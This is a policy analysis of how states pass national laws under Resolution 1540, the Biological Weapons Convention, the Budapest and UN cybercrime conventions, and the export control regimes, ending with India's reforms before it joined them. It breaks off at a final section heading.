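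It seems that much of what the Committee counts is law that states passed for other reasons. But the number of states with a ban on transporting chemical weapons rose from 50 in 2011 to more than 100 in 2016. Some of the increase may be due to better records, but the resolution is the most obvious reason for a state to adopt that ban. The number of states with a ban on using biological weapons also rose, from 115 to 152, although the Biological Weapons Convention already required members to prohibit such weapons. Few parliaments can have thought it urgent to stop private groups from building nuclear missiles, so the row on those missiles may understate what the Council can achieve on a subject that governments take more seriously.

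### Inability or unwillingness

States that have not legislated may be unable to, or they may not care enough. Drafting help is of little use to a government with other priorities, so the remedy depends on the reason. The Committee's regional figures for 2016 give some indication. The first two columns below come from the review. The last is calculated from them, given that 78 of the 332 fields concern the bans in paragraph 2 and the other 254 concern the controls in paragraph 3.

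| Region | All fields filled | Bans | Controls (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28% | 48% | about 22% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39% | 74% | about 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 41% | 61% | about 35% |
| Eastern Europe | 80% | 89% | about 77% |
| Western Europe and others | 85% | 89% | about 84% |
| All states | 48% | 66% | about 42% |

Latin American and Caribbean states had filled three quarters of the fields for bans but little more than a quarter of those for controls, while in Western Europe the two shares were almost the same. This is what one would expect if the obstacle were a lack of capacity, since a legislature can enact a ban with a vote, but controls also need an administration to run them.

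But the figures for controls are low partly because some controls are irrelevant to some states. The Committee applies the same fields to every state, whatever its industry, and the 2016 review acknowledges that it might be useful to account for the differences. A country with no nuclear material has little reason to write rules for storing it, yet the field stays blank unless the country has declared in a binding instrument that it has none. The review does point out that smugglers could still pass through such a country, as with small islands and chemical weapons.

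Capacity alone does not easily explain Eastern Europe's results. Its governments are mostly poorer than Western Europe's, yet they had filled nearly as many fields. Many belong to the European Union, which has its own export control rules, or want to join it. In the journal issue *Domestic Controls* (2024), Paile-Calvo and the US State Department's Office of Export Control Cooperation describe how European and American programmes helped Moldova pass a trade control law that meets both Resolution 1540 and EU requirements. They were describing their own work, but Moldova, as a candidate for EU membership, has a clear incentive to meet EU requirements.

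The same letter says that Qatar passed its trade control law in 2024, twenty years after the resolution. Qatar is one of the richest countries and could have paid for the legal work at any time. Vietnam is a better example of how much work such a law can take, because the two programmes had by then held seven workshops to help draft one. According to UNODA, six of the eleven members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN had export control laws by March 2026.

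In another letter in *Domestic Controls*, Christina McAllister of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, writes that many people regard the resolution as a burden on poorer governments that would rather spend scarce money on development and health. She disagrees, because better control of chemicals also protects health, but she is trying to change priorities rather than supply expertise.

The Committee matches states that want help with states and organisations that offer it. In June 2025 it had 33 requests from 24 states, and 46 states and 20 organisations were offering help. This looks like weak demand, but it could also reflect low capacity, because a ministry needs someone who knows the subject to describe what it lacks. Some offers may not include money, which the 2016 review identified as the obstacle for some requests.

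The Committee believes that direct contact helps, and its review links the rise in Africa's total, about ten percentage points between 2011 and 2016, to closer work with African governments and the African Union. That may be right, but states with the fewest measures in 2011 gained about 12 points on average regardless of region, while those with the most gained about four. Africa started from the lowest base, so its total would probably have risen faster than the average even without the closer work.

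## Why do gaps persist in national laws under the Biological Weapons Convention?

Gaps persist mainly because the Convention requires its members to prevent biological weapons at home but does not specify what their laws must contain, and no office checks those laws. The treaty has been in force since 1975 and had 189 members by September 2025, almost as many as the Chemical Weapons Convention. But when VERTIC surveyed the laws of 141 states in 2012, only 51 had made it a crime to produce biological weapons. More states have passed laws since then, possibly because of Resolution 1540, but members still have not agreed on what makes a law sufficient.

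### What Article IV leaves open

Article IV obliges each member, "in accordance with its constitutional processes", to take "any necessary measures" to stop anyone in its territory from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must also pass penal legislation, apply it to their nationals abroad, name a national authority and report what they have done. Article IV mentions none of these and sets no deadline. It also doesn't mention using the weapons, although the Convention effectively prohibits this, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the treaty's small secretariat.

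Each government decides for itself which measures are necessary to implement the convention. A government with few laboratories might conclude in good faith that its existing criminal code is enough, and no treaty body can overrule it.

Members have since agreed on some guidance. Their 2011 review conference called on them to adopt various measures "including penal legislation" (quoted in Spence, *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2015). UNODA's *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) describes the types of measures that members "may consider", but it has no formal status and adds no obligations.

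Spence, then at VERTIC, sorts the measures into six kinds: definitions, prohibitions with penalties, jurisdiction, biosafety and biosecurity, transfer controls, and enforcement. Biosafety rules are meant to prevent accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity rules to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. Both apply to ordinary hospital and veterinary laboratories, so a full law needs the cooperation of the health and agriculture ministries as well as the police and customs.

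There is a good argument for leaving states so much choice because, as CBW Events notes, they have long recognised that no single arrangement suits every legal system. Antigua and Barbuda has a short act with only penal provisions, while Singapore's act also covers laboratories, transfers and enforcement. A low-capacity state can satisfy Article IV more easily than the Chemical Weapons Convention's seven initial measures, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the state has done so.

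### A four-person unit and an annual form

The Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Members created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006 and increased its staff from three to four in 2022. The unit organises meetings, encourages more states to join and helps members carry out the treaty. The treaty's budget is just over $2.1 million a year, according to the UN brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

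The unit also runs an annual exchange of information, which members agreed to in 1986 to reduce mutual suspicion. In 1991 they added legislation to the topics it covers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Members send in their forms by 15 April each year, and those with no changes can tick a box for "Nothing new to declare".

Members face no penalty for failing to submit a report. As of September 2025, the highest number to report in one year was 113, so about two in five members did not report even in that year. The listed tasks of the convention's Implementation Support Unit do not include assessing whether the reported laws are adequate.

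### What the counts measure

VERTIC carried out the first study of members' laws in 2003 and found significant gaps. The figures below come from a later survey that VERTIC (2012) presented to the members. They are too old to describe current laws, but they show which kinds of law states tend to pass and which they neglect.

| Measure in national law, November 2012 | All 141 states | Africa (46) | Asia (40) | Eastern Europe (15) | Latin America and Caribbean (31) | Western and other (9) |
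|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime to produce biological weapons | 51 (36%) | 13% | 33% | 93% | 35% | 78% |
| Crime to use them | 47 (33%) | 13% | 33% | 80% | 39% | 44% |
| Authorisation for work with dangerous agents | 42 (30%) | 13% | 20% | 47% | 48% | 67% |
| Measures to secure stored agents | 13 (9%) | 2% | 10% | 27% | 10% | 11% |
| Authorisation for exports and imports | 86 (61%) | 37% | 63% | 87% | 77% | 78% |
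| Controls on transit | 33 (23%) | 7% | 23% | 87% | 13% | 44% |

Export and import permits were the most common measure in the table, but many of them probably come from animal and public health laws unrelated to weapons. Rules for storing dangerous agents securely were rare everywhere, even in Eastern Europe, where almost every state had made production a crime.

The survey included only nine Western states, which lowers the global shares a little. If VERTIC had surveyed twenty more Western states with similar laws, the share of states that criminalised production would have been about 41% instead of 36%.

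The 1540 Committee's figures for 2016 were much higher. It found that 105 of 193 states had some means of enforcing a ban on making biological weapons, and 135 had some means of enforcing a ban on using them. Part of the difference is that four more years had passed. But the Committee also used a looser standard than VERTIC, which looked for penalties for particular acts involving biological weapons. VERTIC's survey template, described in its *Legislative Analysis Tools*, lists 137 measures for the biological treaty.

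In August 2023, VERTIC and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched a public database of members' laws. UNIDIR's *Soft Launch of the Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation Measures Database* describes it as a way to compare approaches and identify gaps. The database makes the laws much easier to find, but it cannot replace an official count because members have no duty to supply their laws.

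Counting laws also does not measure whether they work. VERTIC's *Background documents* lists a 2018 article on an error in the American biological weapons law that led to criminal charges being dropped, and a 2020 article on the error's correction.

### Did Resolution 1540 cause the rise?

In *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, De Vries (2023) found a clear increase in the penal legislation that states had adopted on biological weapons over the previous 18 years. The increase coincides with the adoption of Resolution 1540 in 2004.

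The timing suggests that Resolution 1540 had an effect, though it was only one of several new pressures. Article IV had been in force for almost thirty years by then, so something newer must explain why more parliaments began to act.

Concern about terrorism was already growing in 1998, when Pearson and Sims wrote in *National Implementation Measures* that the Aum Shinrikyo attack in Tokyo in March 1995 had underlined the importance of penal legislation. In 2001 the Security Council ordered states to criminalise terrorist financing. In 2003 the OPCW began to press governments, under an action plan, to pass chemical weapons laws, and a ministry drafting one can add biological weapons to the same bill. India and South Africa, for example, each have a single law on weapons of mass destruction.

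The Convention's members were also paying more attention to national laws. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2007 Meeting of States Parties* (2007), the 2006 review conference put the enforcement of national legislation on the agenda for annual meetings from 2007. In 2008, VERTIC received funding for a multi-year programme of legal help.

The content of the laws is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing. De Vries found that some laws deal with biological weapons in general, while others deal with them only in the context of terrorism. The terrorism laws leave part of Article IV unfulfilled, because they may not cover people who make the weapons purely for money. They were probably prompted more by the Security Council than by the Convention, since Article IV does not mention terrorism. However, some may be responses to the 2001 resolution or the counter-terrorism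 treaties rather than to Resolution 1540. A general ban would satisfy both Article IV and Resolution 1540, so its text does not show which one prompted it. Resolution 1540 probably led some states to legislate, but the evidence does not show how many would have done so without it.

### How much the chemical treaty's machinery explains

Nearly every state belongs to both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so the same parliaments and ministries have had to implement both. A general lack of money or officials therefore cannot by itself explain why a government passed one law and not the other. In July 2012, the year of VERTIC's survey, 132 members of the chemical treaty (70%) had reported prohibitions and penalties, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012). That is about twice the share VERTIC found for biological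 weapons, although the chemical treaty was 22 years newer.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the OPCW relies on what governments report. But the gap is large enough that different methods are unlikely to explain all of it.

Three features of the chemical treaty probably help. Its list of required elements gives officials a definite task, its staff can review their drafts, and the yearly report gives the staff a reason to keep asking members about their laws. OPCW (2019) explains that members' replies to its annual request allow it to clarify which laws they have, conduct legal reviews and offer suitable help.

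Members of the chemical treaty also have a practical need for a law because of its industry declarations and inspections. The biological treaty has no inspections, and CBW Events points out that without routine visits a state has less incentive to maintain rigorous implementation. The number of measures required does not seem to be the obstacle, since VERTIC's template for the chemical treaty has more of them (163) than its template for the biological treaty.

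The chemical treaty has all these features, so comparing the two treaties does not reveal which feature matters most. Its history suggests that they work slowly. Even with an action plan and years of reminders, the share of members with laws covering all the key areas rose only from about a third in 2003 to 47% in July 2012. Adding similar features to the biological treaty would probably produce more laws, but some members would still have none decades later.

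Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already get some of this help from elsewhere. In *Approaching 40 years of support for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), Larry MacFaul of VERTIC calls the treaty "startlingly under-resourced" but reports that VERTIC has supported over 150 states with their laws. UNODA is running a four-year project in Africa. The Comoros joined the Convention in February 2025 and held a national implementation workshop that July. The Convention's Implementation Support Unit says some assistance may not be available to non-members, though VERTIC also helps states that are preparing to join.

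### Why members have not agreed on a remedy

The 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, where members could agree on a list of required elements for national laws or a yearly report on those laws. The group has up to 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 to cover seven topics, including national implementation, verification and technical cooperation.

The group discussed national laws in August 2023, with papers from Japan, Britain, Russia, the United States and Ukraine, and again in December 2024 and August 2025. For the August 2025 session, the chair circulated draft recommendations on all seven topics. According to CBW Events, the section on national implementation was the shortest and mostly encouraged members to adopt codes of conduct and laboratory standards, submit their annual forms on time, name contact points and raise awareness. These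 steps would not settle what a national law must contain.

Disagreements over verification and cooperation make further progress on national laws harder. Negotiators spent the 1990s on a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in the following decade. Those who want verification settled first can argue that governments will neglect their national laws unless inspections give them a reason to maintain them. But inspectors need accurate declarations, which depend on effective laws, so there is a case for starting with either.

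The dispute over cooperation affects the content of the laws more directly. Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that some delegations consider it contrary to that article to deny export licences for peaceful goods. Others stress how hard it is to control goods that have both peaceful and military uses. A required national law would presumably include export licensing, so members would have to address this disagreement before agreeing on the list.

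Agreement at the 2022 conference depended on a promise to develop a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. In December 2024, many members wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt that mechanism and another for reviewing scientific developments. Russia halted the plan with its own interpretation of the working group's mandate. Thirty-nine states gave a different interpretation in a joint paper, but under past practice a special conference would have needed consensus to reach an outcome.

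The working group's report also requires consensus and is meant to cover the whole mandate, so a dispute about another topic can hold up a recommendation on national laws that nobody opposes. Members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but procedural deadlock prevented the group from adopting a substantive final report, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Any report the group does adopt will go to the next review conference, unless members call a special conference sooner. *Youth BWC Reflections*, by Sasi Kumar and Chinchilla-Adell, gives the date of the review conference as December 2027.

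## How does the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime get states to legislate before they join?

Unlike the members of the chemical and biological weapons treaties, the members of the Budapest Convention review a country's law, or a draft of it, before they agree to invite the country to join. The check is limited, because a draft is enough to pass it and more than half of the parties never had to go through it. By December 2026 the convention had 84 parties, and another 13 states had signed it or held an invitation. The laws it calls for have spread further than its membership, and by the end of 2025, 134 states had most of the required offences.

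The practice of the Budapest Convention's members is one of the clearest examples of requiring states to legislate before they join, though the Convention is not strictly a technology control regime. It criminalizes the misuse of computers but does not restrict who may make or buy them.

### What members must enact

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the Convention for signature in November 2001, and it came into force in July 2004. Parties to the Convention must have domestic laws covering offences, investigative powers and cooperation with other parties.

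According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, the offences include breaking into a computer system, interfering with data or systems, and computer-related fraud and forgery. Members must also criminalise producing, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material.

Articles 16 to 21 cover the powers investigators need to secure electronic evidence, such as ordering a company to preserve data, searching a computer or intercepting messages. Article 15 makes these powers subject to human rights safeguards. The powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, including murder as well as hacking. A country therefore has to change its general rules of criminal procedure, which is harder than adding a few offences to the criminal code.

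Members must also be able to extradite suspects, give one another legal assistance and answer urgent requests at any hour. This gives existing members a reason to care about a newcomer's law. If police in Peru ask Fiji to preserve an email account before the provider deletes it, the request is useless unless Fijian law lets somebody order the provider to keep it. Other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention lose much less from day to day when a small island state has no statute implementing the treaty.

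### From draft law to membership

The condition on domestic law is a matter of the parties' practice, not of the treaty's text. The Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* describes the part about the law, and a 2022 note from the Council of Europe's treaty office gives the formal procedure. Together they make six steps:

1. The country passes or drafts a law which indicates that it has implemented the Convention or is likely to.
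2. Its foreign minister, or another authorised representative, writes to the Council's Secretary General to express interest in joining.
3. The Council's staff consult all its member states, including any that have not joined the Convention, and the parties from outside the Council.
4. A group of diplomats who deal with legal cooperation examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body. The parties must consent unanimously.
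5. The Council sends the invitation. Under a rule of April 2013, it is valid for five years.
6. The country completes its own procedures, deposits its instrument of accession in Strasbourg and names the authorities that will handle requests from other members.

The Convention takes effect for a country three to four months after it deposits its instrument of accession. Papua New Guinea deposited its instrument on 6 May 2026 and became bound on 1 September.

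Only the first step concerns the content of the law. The treaty office's note does not require a country to prove at deposit that its draft became a statute, so a government could in principle join with only a bill that its parliament never passed. The five-year limit offers some protection, since a country that takes too long presumably has to apply again and let the parties review it again.

Even a country with a good law has no right to an invitation, because any single party can block a candidate for any reason. The committee that represents the parties also considers more than cybercrime statutes. The Council of Europe's *33rd T-CY Plenary adopts Workplan 2026–2027* (2025), a report of the committee's meeting, describes respect for human rights and the rule of law as "essential" for every state that applies.

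Members of the Council of Europe can sign and ratify the Convention without an invitation, as can the four other countries that helped to draft it: Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. This group accounts for 48 of the 84 parties, and the other 36 joined by invitation.

The parties continue to check on one another after they join. The papers listed in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries* for November 2025 include the follow-up to an assessment of Article 19, which covers the search and seizure of computer data.

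### How far the laws have spread

The Council of Europe counted national cybercrime laws in 2013 and has done so every year since 2018. The figures below come from its *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026), which covers all 193 UN members. The offences and powers columns show how many states had them "largely in place" in January 2013 and December 2025. The last column shows how many states were parties, signatories or invitees to the Convention in December 2025.

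| Region | States | Offences, 2013 | Offences, 2025 | Powers, 2013 | Powers, 2025 | Linked to the treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 34 | 5 | 27 | 18 |
| Americas | 35 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 19 | 18 |
| Asia | 42 | 13 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Europe | 48 | 38 | 46 | 31 | 37 | 46 |
| Oceania | 14 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| All | 193 | 70 | 134 | 50 | 104 | 97 |

The number of states with the offences "largely in place" rose by about five a year. These states have specific provisions corresponding to most of the Convention's articles on offences, though the Council warns that the provisions may not fully match the Convention. The number of states with complete chemical weapons laws has risen by about two a year since 2013, but that count started from a higher base and uses a stricter standard.

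Legislation on procedural powers has lagged behind legislation on offences everywhere except Oceania. The Council of Europe says this is because reforming criminal procedure is more complex and governments may be reluctant to create powers that their police and courts cannot yet use. Many countries still rely on general search and seizure rules.

Countries outside the treaty have passed these laws too. At least 37 of the 134 states with the offences had no link to the Convention, since only 97 states were linked to it. The same calculation, done region by region, shows that at least 16 unlinked states had the powers, nine of them in Africa.

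One explanation is that the Convention serves as a free model law. The Council of Europe estimates that 164 states have used it as a guideline or source for at least some of their provisions. The Council's cybercrime office in Bucharest also helps countries that have not joined. The office's activity report lists 294 activities in 2025 and a staff of 47 (Council of Europe 2026), while the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has a staff of four. By the end of 2025, officials from 186 states had taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities.

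The office presents the rise from 70 to 134 states as the direct result of its work. That seems too strong, because governments have their own reasons to act against online fraud and ransomware, which hurt voters and companies at home. Chemical weapons are a remote problem for most countries. Of the 27 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention with no reported law in July 2025, Benin, Papua New Guinea, Sierra Leone and Tonga now belong to the Budapest Convention, and Kenya, Malawi and Mozambique have been invited to join.

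These seven countries evidently produced at least a draft cybercrime law, so a shortage of lawyers cannot fully explain why they have no chemical weapons law. The prospect of membership may have encouraged them, but so may a greater need for a cybercrime law than for a chemical weapons law. The number of states that legislated without joining suggests that need mattered a good deal.

Countries can also get help drafting legislation before they join. According to the Bucharest office, the countries that joined or asked to join in 2025 did so after receiving its support, particularly with reforming domestic law. The new parties that year were Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Vanuatu and New Zealand, three of which are poor or very small.

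However, lists of parties and invitees do not include states that the parties discouraged or that never asked to join. The record therefore shows that countries with little capacity can meet the condition, but not how many it has deterred.

### Why membership did not guarantee the law in Europe

In Europe, 46 of the 48 states are linked to the treaty, but only 37 have the investigative powers largely in place, so at least nine linked states do not. One of the 46, Ireland, has signed but not ratified the treaty, so at least eight of those nine are full parties.

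The European figure has also fallen, from 39 in 2020 to 37 in 2025, and the Council does not explain why. It seems unlikely that two governments abolished these powers, so the Council may have judged some laws more strictly. The Council says these powers are sometimes hard to identify without a detailed assessment, and that some countries put them in secondary regulations. The true gap could therefore be smaller than nine.

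This is weaker evidence against the law-first practice than it first appears, because all 46 linked European states are members of the Council of Europe and did not need an invitation. Their record shows that parties do not always have the full law, particularly when nobody examined it beforehand. Testing whether the examination works would require data on the 36 parties that joined by invitation, but the Council's regional totals do not separate them from other states in their regions. In Africa, for example, 27 states have the powers and 18 have a link to the treaty, but the totals do not show how many have both.

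### Kazakhstan, Mexico and the long wait

Kazakhstan joined about three and a half years after its invitation. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) shows that the invitation was valid until April 2028. Invitations last five years, so the Council must have issued it around April 2023. Under the usual practice, Kazakhstan would have had at least a draft law to show by then.

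Kazakhstan's parliament, the Kurultai, ratified the Convention in September 2026. Its stated reason for joining was to cooperate with the other parties in detecting, investigating and prosecuting cybercrime, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan’s Kurultai ratifies Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. The president signed the ratification law on 12 October. That week a Kazakh delegation handed the documents to the Council's Secretary General in Strasbourg, according to Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026).

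The process can go faster. Seychelles was invited in 2025 and was a party by December 2026.

Mexico's invitation is the only one with no expiry date, which suggests that the Council issued it before it introduced the five-year limit in April 2013. If so, Mexico has had an open invitation for more than thirteen years without joining.

The Council's list does not explain the delay, but its survey describes common problems. Many governments start a reform but do not finish it, and the draft is left pending for years or abandoned. Some hold back because they lack the capacity to apply the law, and others pass it without the regulations it needs. By the end of 2025, 187 states had carried out or begun a reform, and 134 had the offences largely in place.

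The benefits of being invited may also weaken a state's incentive to finish joining. An invited state can already attend the committee of the parties as an observer, and the Bucharest office gives parties and invited states priority for help with matters other than legislation. It cannot yet use the Convention as a legal basis for requests to other members, but a government that seldom needs evidence from abroad, or can get it under other agreements, may not hurry to join.

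An expiry date should help with this, but it is not clear how strictly the Council applies it. Trinidad and Tobago's invitation was due to expire in October 2026, yet the country was still on the list in December. The Council may have extended the invitation or not updated the page.

Ireland and South Africa have not joined either, although neither needs an invitation, so the parties' scrutiny of their laws is not what is holding them back. South Africa helped to draft the Convention more than twenty years ago but has signed and not ratified it.

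### The UN convention, which any state can join

Countries can now also choose the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Like the Budapest Convention, it obliges its parties to criminalise listed conduct, but existing members do not have to approve a newcomer or review its law. Each government ratifies and legislates by its own procedures.

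According to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*, 72 states signed the UN convention at its opening. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that the total had reached 96 by 4 December 2026. The United States is not among them. Ireland and South Africa both signed on the first day.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, and the treaty needs 40 to come into force. Nicaragua may be next, since its parliament approved the treaty unanimously in early December (ABC Color, *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU*, 2026). So removing the entry condition has not led to rapid entry so far, but a little over a year is too short for a fair test. The Budapest Convention itself took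 more than two and a half years to come into force.

The three ratifications also show how states can fit a treaty to their existing law. Qatar declared that it was not bound by Articles 14 to 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, partly because they contradict its national legislation. Azerbaijan limited some offences to cases of serious harm. Viet Nam declared that the treaty does not take effect directly in its domestic law, so the treaty's provisions depend on Vietnamese legislation. The Budapest Convention also allows some reservations, but its parties can review a candidate's law before deciding whether to admit it.

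An open treaty also admits states that the Budapest parties might well refuse. Russia, Iran and North Korea all signed the UN convention in Hanoi. Like the Budapest Convention, it obliges members to help one another with evidence. FIRE, an American free speech group, warns in *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills* that members could use the UN convention to request data on people accused of any crime that carries at least four years in prison, which in many countries includes crimes of speech. The practice of having states legislate before they join, combined with a right to refuse them, protects existing members from such partners, whether or not it improves the quality of the law.

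FIRE also blames the UN treaty for encouraging repressive national bills, including Malaysia's Cybercrimes Bill 2026, which parliament has passed. The bill provides up to seven years in prison for certain realistic computer-generated content made with intent to break another law. Article 19, another free speech group, says it could apply to satire and journalism. But Malaysia also received a Budapest invitation in 2025, and it is unclear from the bill which treaty influenced it more. The case does illustrate the risk of accepting a draft law, because the Budapest parties agreed to invite Malaysia before its parliament passed the final text.

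The two treaties may also help each other. The Bucharest office believes the UN negotiations are one reason interest in the Budapest Convention has grown since 2022. It also credits the Convention's new protocol, which would let investigators request data directly from service providers in other member countries. Five states must ratify the protocol before it takes effect, and four had done so by June 2026.

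Under the UN treaty, any examination of members' laws will come after they join, when a conference of the parties reviews how they have carried out the treaty. Governments have yet to agree on the conference's rules, and talks in January 2026 failed to reach consensus, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026) in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* The disputed points include how far outside groups may take part and whether speakers may refer to the situation in a particular country.

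## What did India have to change to enter the export control regimes?

India had to pass a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, widen its foreign trade act and rewrite its list of controlled exports to match the lists existing members use. After these changes it entered the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. A fourth regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), still has not admitted it, mainly because India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), an objection that better export laws cannot remove.

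All four regimes are informal, so members carry out what they agree through national laws. As with the Budapest Convention, members look at a country's laws before admitting it, but these regimes put more of what they require of those laws in writing.

### What the regimes ask of applicants

Each regime coordinates its members' export licensing for one family of goods. The dates and membership figures below come from *The export control regimes*, a chapter by Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues in SIPRI's yearbook. The last column draws on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*, the MTCR's *Membership*, the Australia Group's *Membership* and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015).

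| Regime | Founded | Goods covered | Members, January 2018 | What it asks about an applicant's export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 48 | A "legally-based domestic export control system" that gives effect to the group's guidelines |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43 | Controls on every listed item, penalties, and willingness to enforce them |
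| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts | 35 | A "legally based effective export control system", effectively enforced |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1995 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses | 42 | "Fully effective export controls" |

The Australia Group is the strictest on paper. A candidate must send detailed information about its export control laws and policy, and it must meet every criterion. The other three regimes treat their requirements more as factors to weigh. The MTCR also sends teams from four member states to the candidate's capital.

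All four regimes admit new members only by consensus, so a single member can block even a candidate with excellent laws. *Locating India within the Global Non-Proliferation Architecture*, a working paper by Rajagopalan and Biswas for the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, describes admission as essentially a political decision that the written criteria help inform.

The regimes also consider whether the applicant makes, exports or ships the goods in question. Small states can still qualify. Malta and Cyprus, for example, belong to the NSG, which takes goods in transit into account. But a country with no relevant industry and little transit trade has a weak case. In June 2016 thirty states belonged to all four regimes, according to Rajagopalan and Biswas, and none of them was African.

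### How India went from target to applicant

India used to regard the regimes as directed against it, with some reason. Countries founded the NSG in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The MTCR's founders began their talks in 1983, the year India announced its missile programme, and their rules did not distinguish between military missiles and civilian space rockets. India's space agency lost much of its foreign cooperation as a result. Sood (2018), who set up and led the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry, recalls in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* that India saw the controls as another form of neo-colonialism.

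He gives several reasons for the change of mind. China was helping Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes, so India had an interest in stricter controls on others. Dual-use chemicals from Indian manufacturers were reaching Iran and Iraq while chemical weapons were in use there. India's economy was also opening to foreign trade.

India issued a list of controlled chemicals in March 1993 and a broader list of strategic goods in April 1995. In April 2000 it replaced the broader list with SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technology). So when India sought to join the regimes, it already had a licensing system and officials who knew how to run it.

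### The 2005 act and the nuclear deal

The main new statute was the Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems (Prohibition of Unlawful Activities) Act of June 2005. Section 8 bans making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting or transferring these weapons, and section 14 sets the penalties, according to an assessment of India approved by the 1540 Committee (2020). The act also covers technology transfers, brokering, and goods that only pass through India. Its "catch-all" control lets the government stop the export of an unlisted item if the buyer might use it for a weapon.

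Rajagopalan and Biswas write that India passed the act to carry out Resolution 1540. But India was also negotiating with the United States, and on 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. India promised "comprehensive export control legislation" and said it would align its controls with NSG and MTCR guidelines. Preliminary talks had begun by 2004, so the timing does not show whether the resolution or the prospect of a deal mattered more.

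The Hyde Act of 2006, the US law that allowed the deal, then made the promise a legal condition by requiring the president to confirm that India had harmonised its export controls with the two regimes. India revised SCOMET several times between 2005 and 2008, and in September 2008 it notified the MTCR that it would follow the regime's guidelines.

That same month, the NSG's members exempted India from the rule that a buyer of nuclear goods must put all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to IAEA inspection.

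India therefore gained access to the nuclear market eight years before it joined any of the regimes. The conditions for access included both export control reform and the inspections, and the American government had done much of the persuading. In November 2010, President Barack Obama announced support for Indian membership of all four regimes.

### Rewriting the control list

In 2010, India's parliament amended the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act of 1992 to widen its controls on dual-use goods. The government maintains its export control list, SCOMET, under this act. Most of the remaining changes were to the list, which officials could revise by public notice without returning to parliament.

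India had aligned SCOMET with the NSG's lists by then, but SCOMET still differed slightly from the MTCR's list, mostly in how it described the items. A March 2013 notice dealt with these differences. The MTCR changed its list in October 2014, and India copied the changes in March 2015. A US State Department official told Rajagopalan and Biswas that the Indian update covered all of them. India formally applied to join the MTCR in June 2015.

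Joining the Australia Group took longer. India had already met its obligations under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, but the group's lists go further. In April 2016, SCOMET did not yet include 25 chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons, or fermenters, freeze-dryers and other biological equipment. Many of those chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so controlling them meant more paperwork for one of India's largest industries.

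For the Wassenaar Arrangement, India published a list of 16 categories of defence equipment in August 2015. In 2017 it revised its military and dual-use lists to match Wassenaar's, which Bauer and colleagues describe as "clearing another hurdle", and the members admitted it that December. The Australia Group's members did not agree to admit India at their June 2017 meeting, despite strong support, but they reached consensus afterwards and admitted it on 19 January 2018. Since the group makes no exceptions, India had presumably added the missing items by then.

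The list has little effect unless officials can judge applications under it. An Indian exporter applies to the trade directorate, which passes the application to the agency with the relevant expertise, such as the space or defence research agency. An inter-ministerial group must then approve the licence unanimously. The buyer has to certify the purpose of the goods and promise not to pass them on without India's consent. Applications for nuclear exports go straight to the Department of Atomic Energy. Customs officers can confiscate goods that leave without a licence, and in 2013 the customs department introduced a computer system to help identify risky exports.

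India could staff this system because its nuclear, space and defence agencies already employed many engineers who could tell whether a particular pump or valve would suit a weapons plant. Few low-capacity states have engineers with this expertise.

### What the reforms did and did not get India

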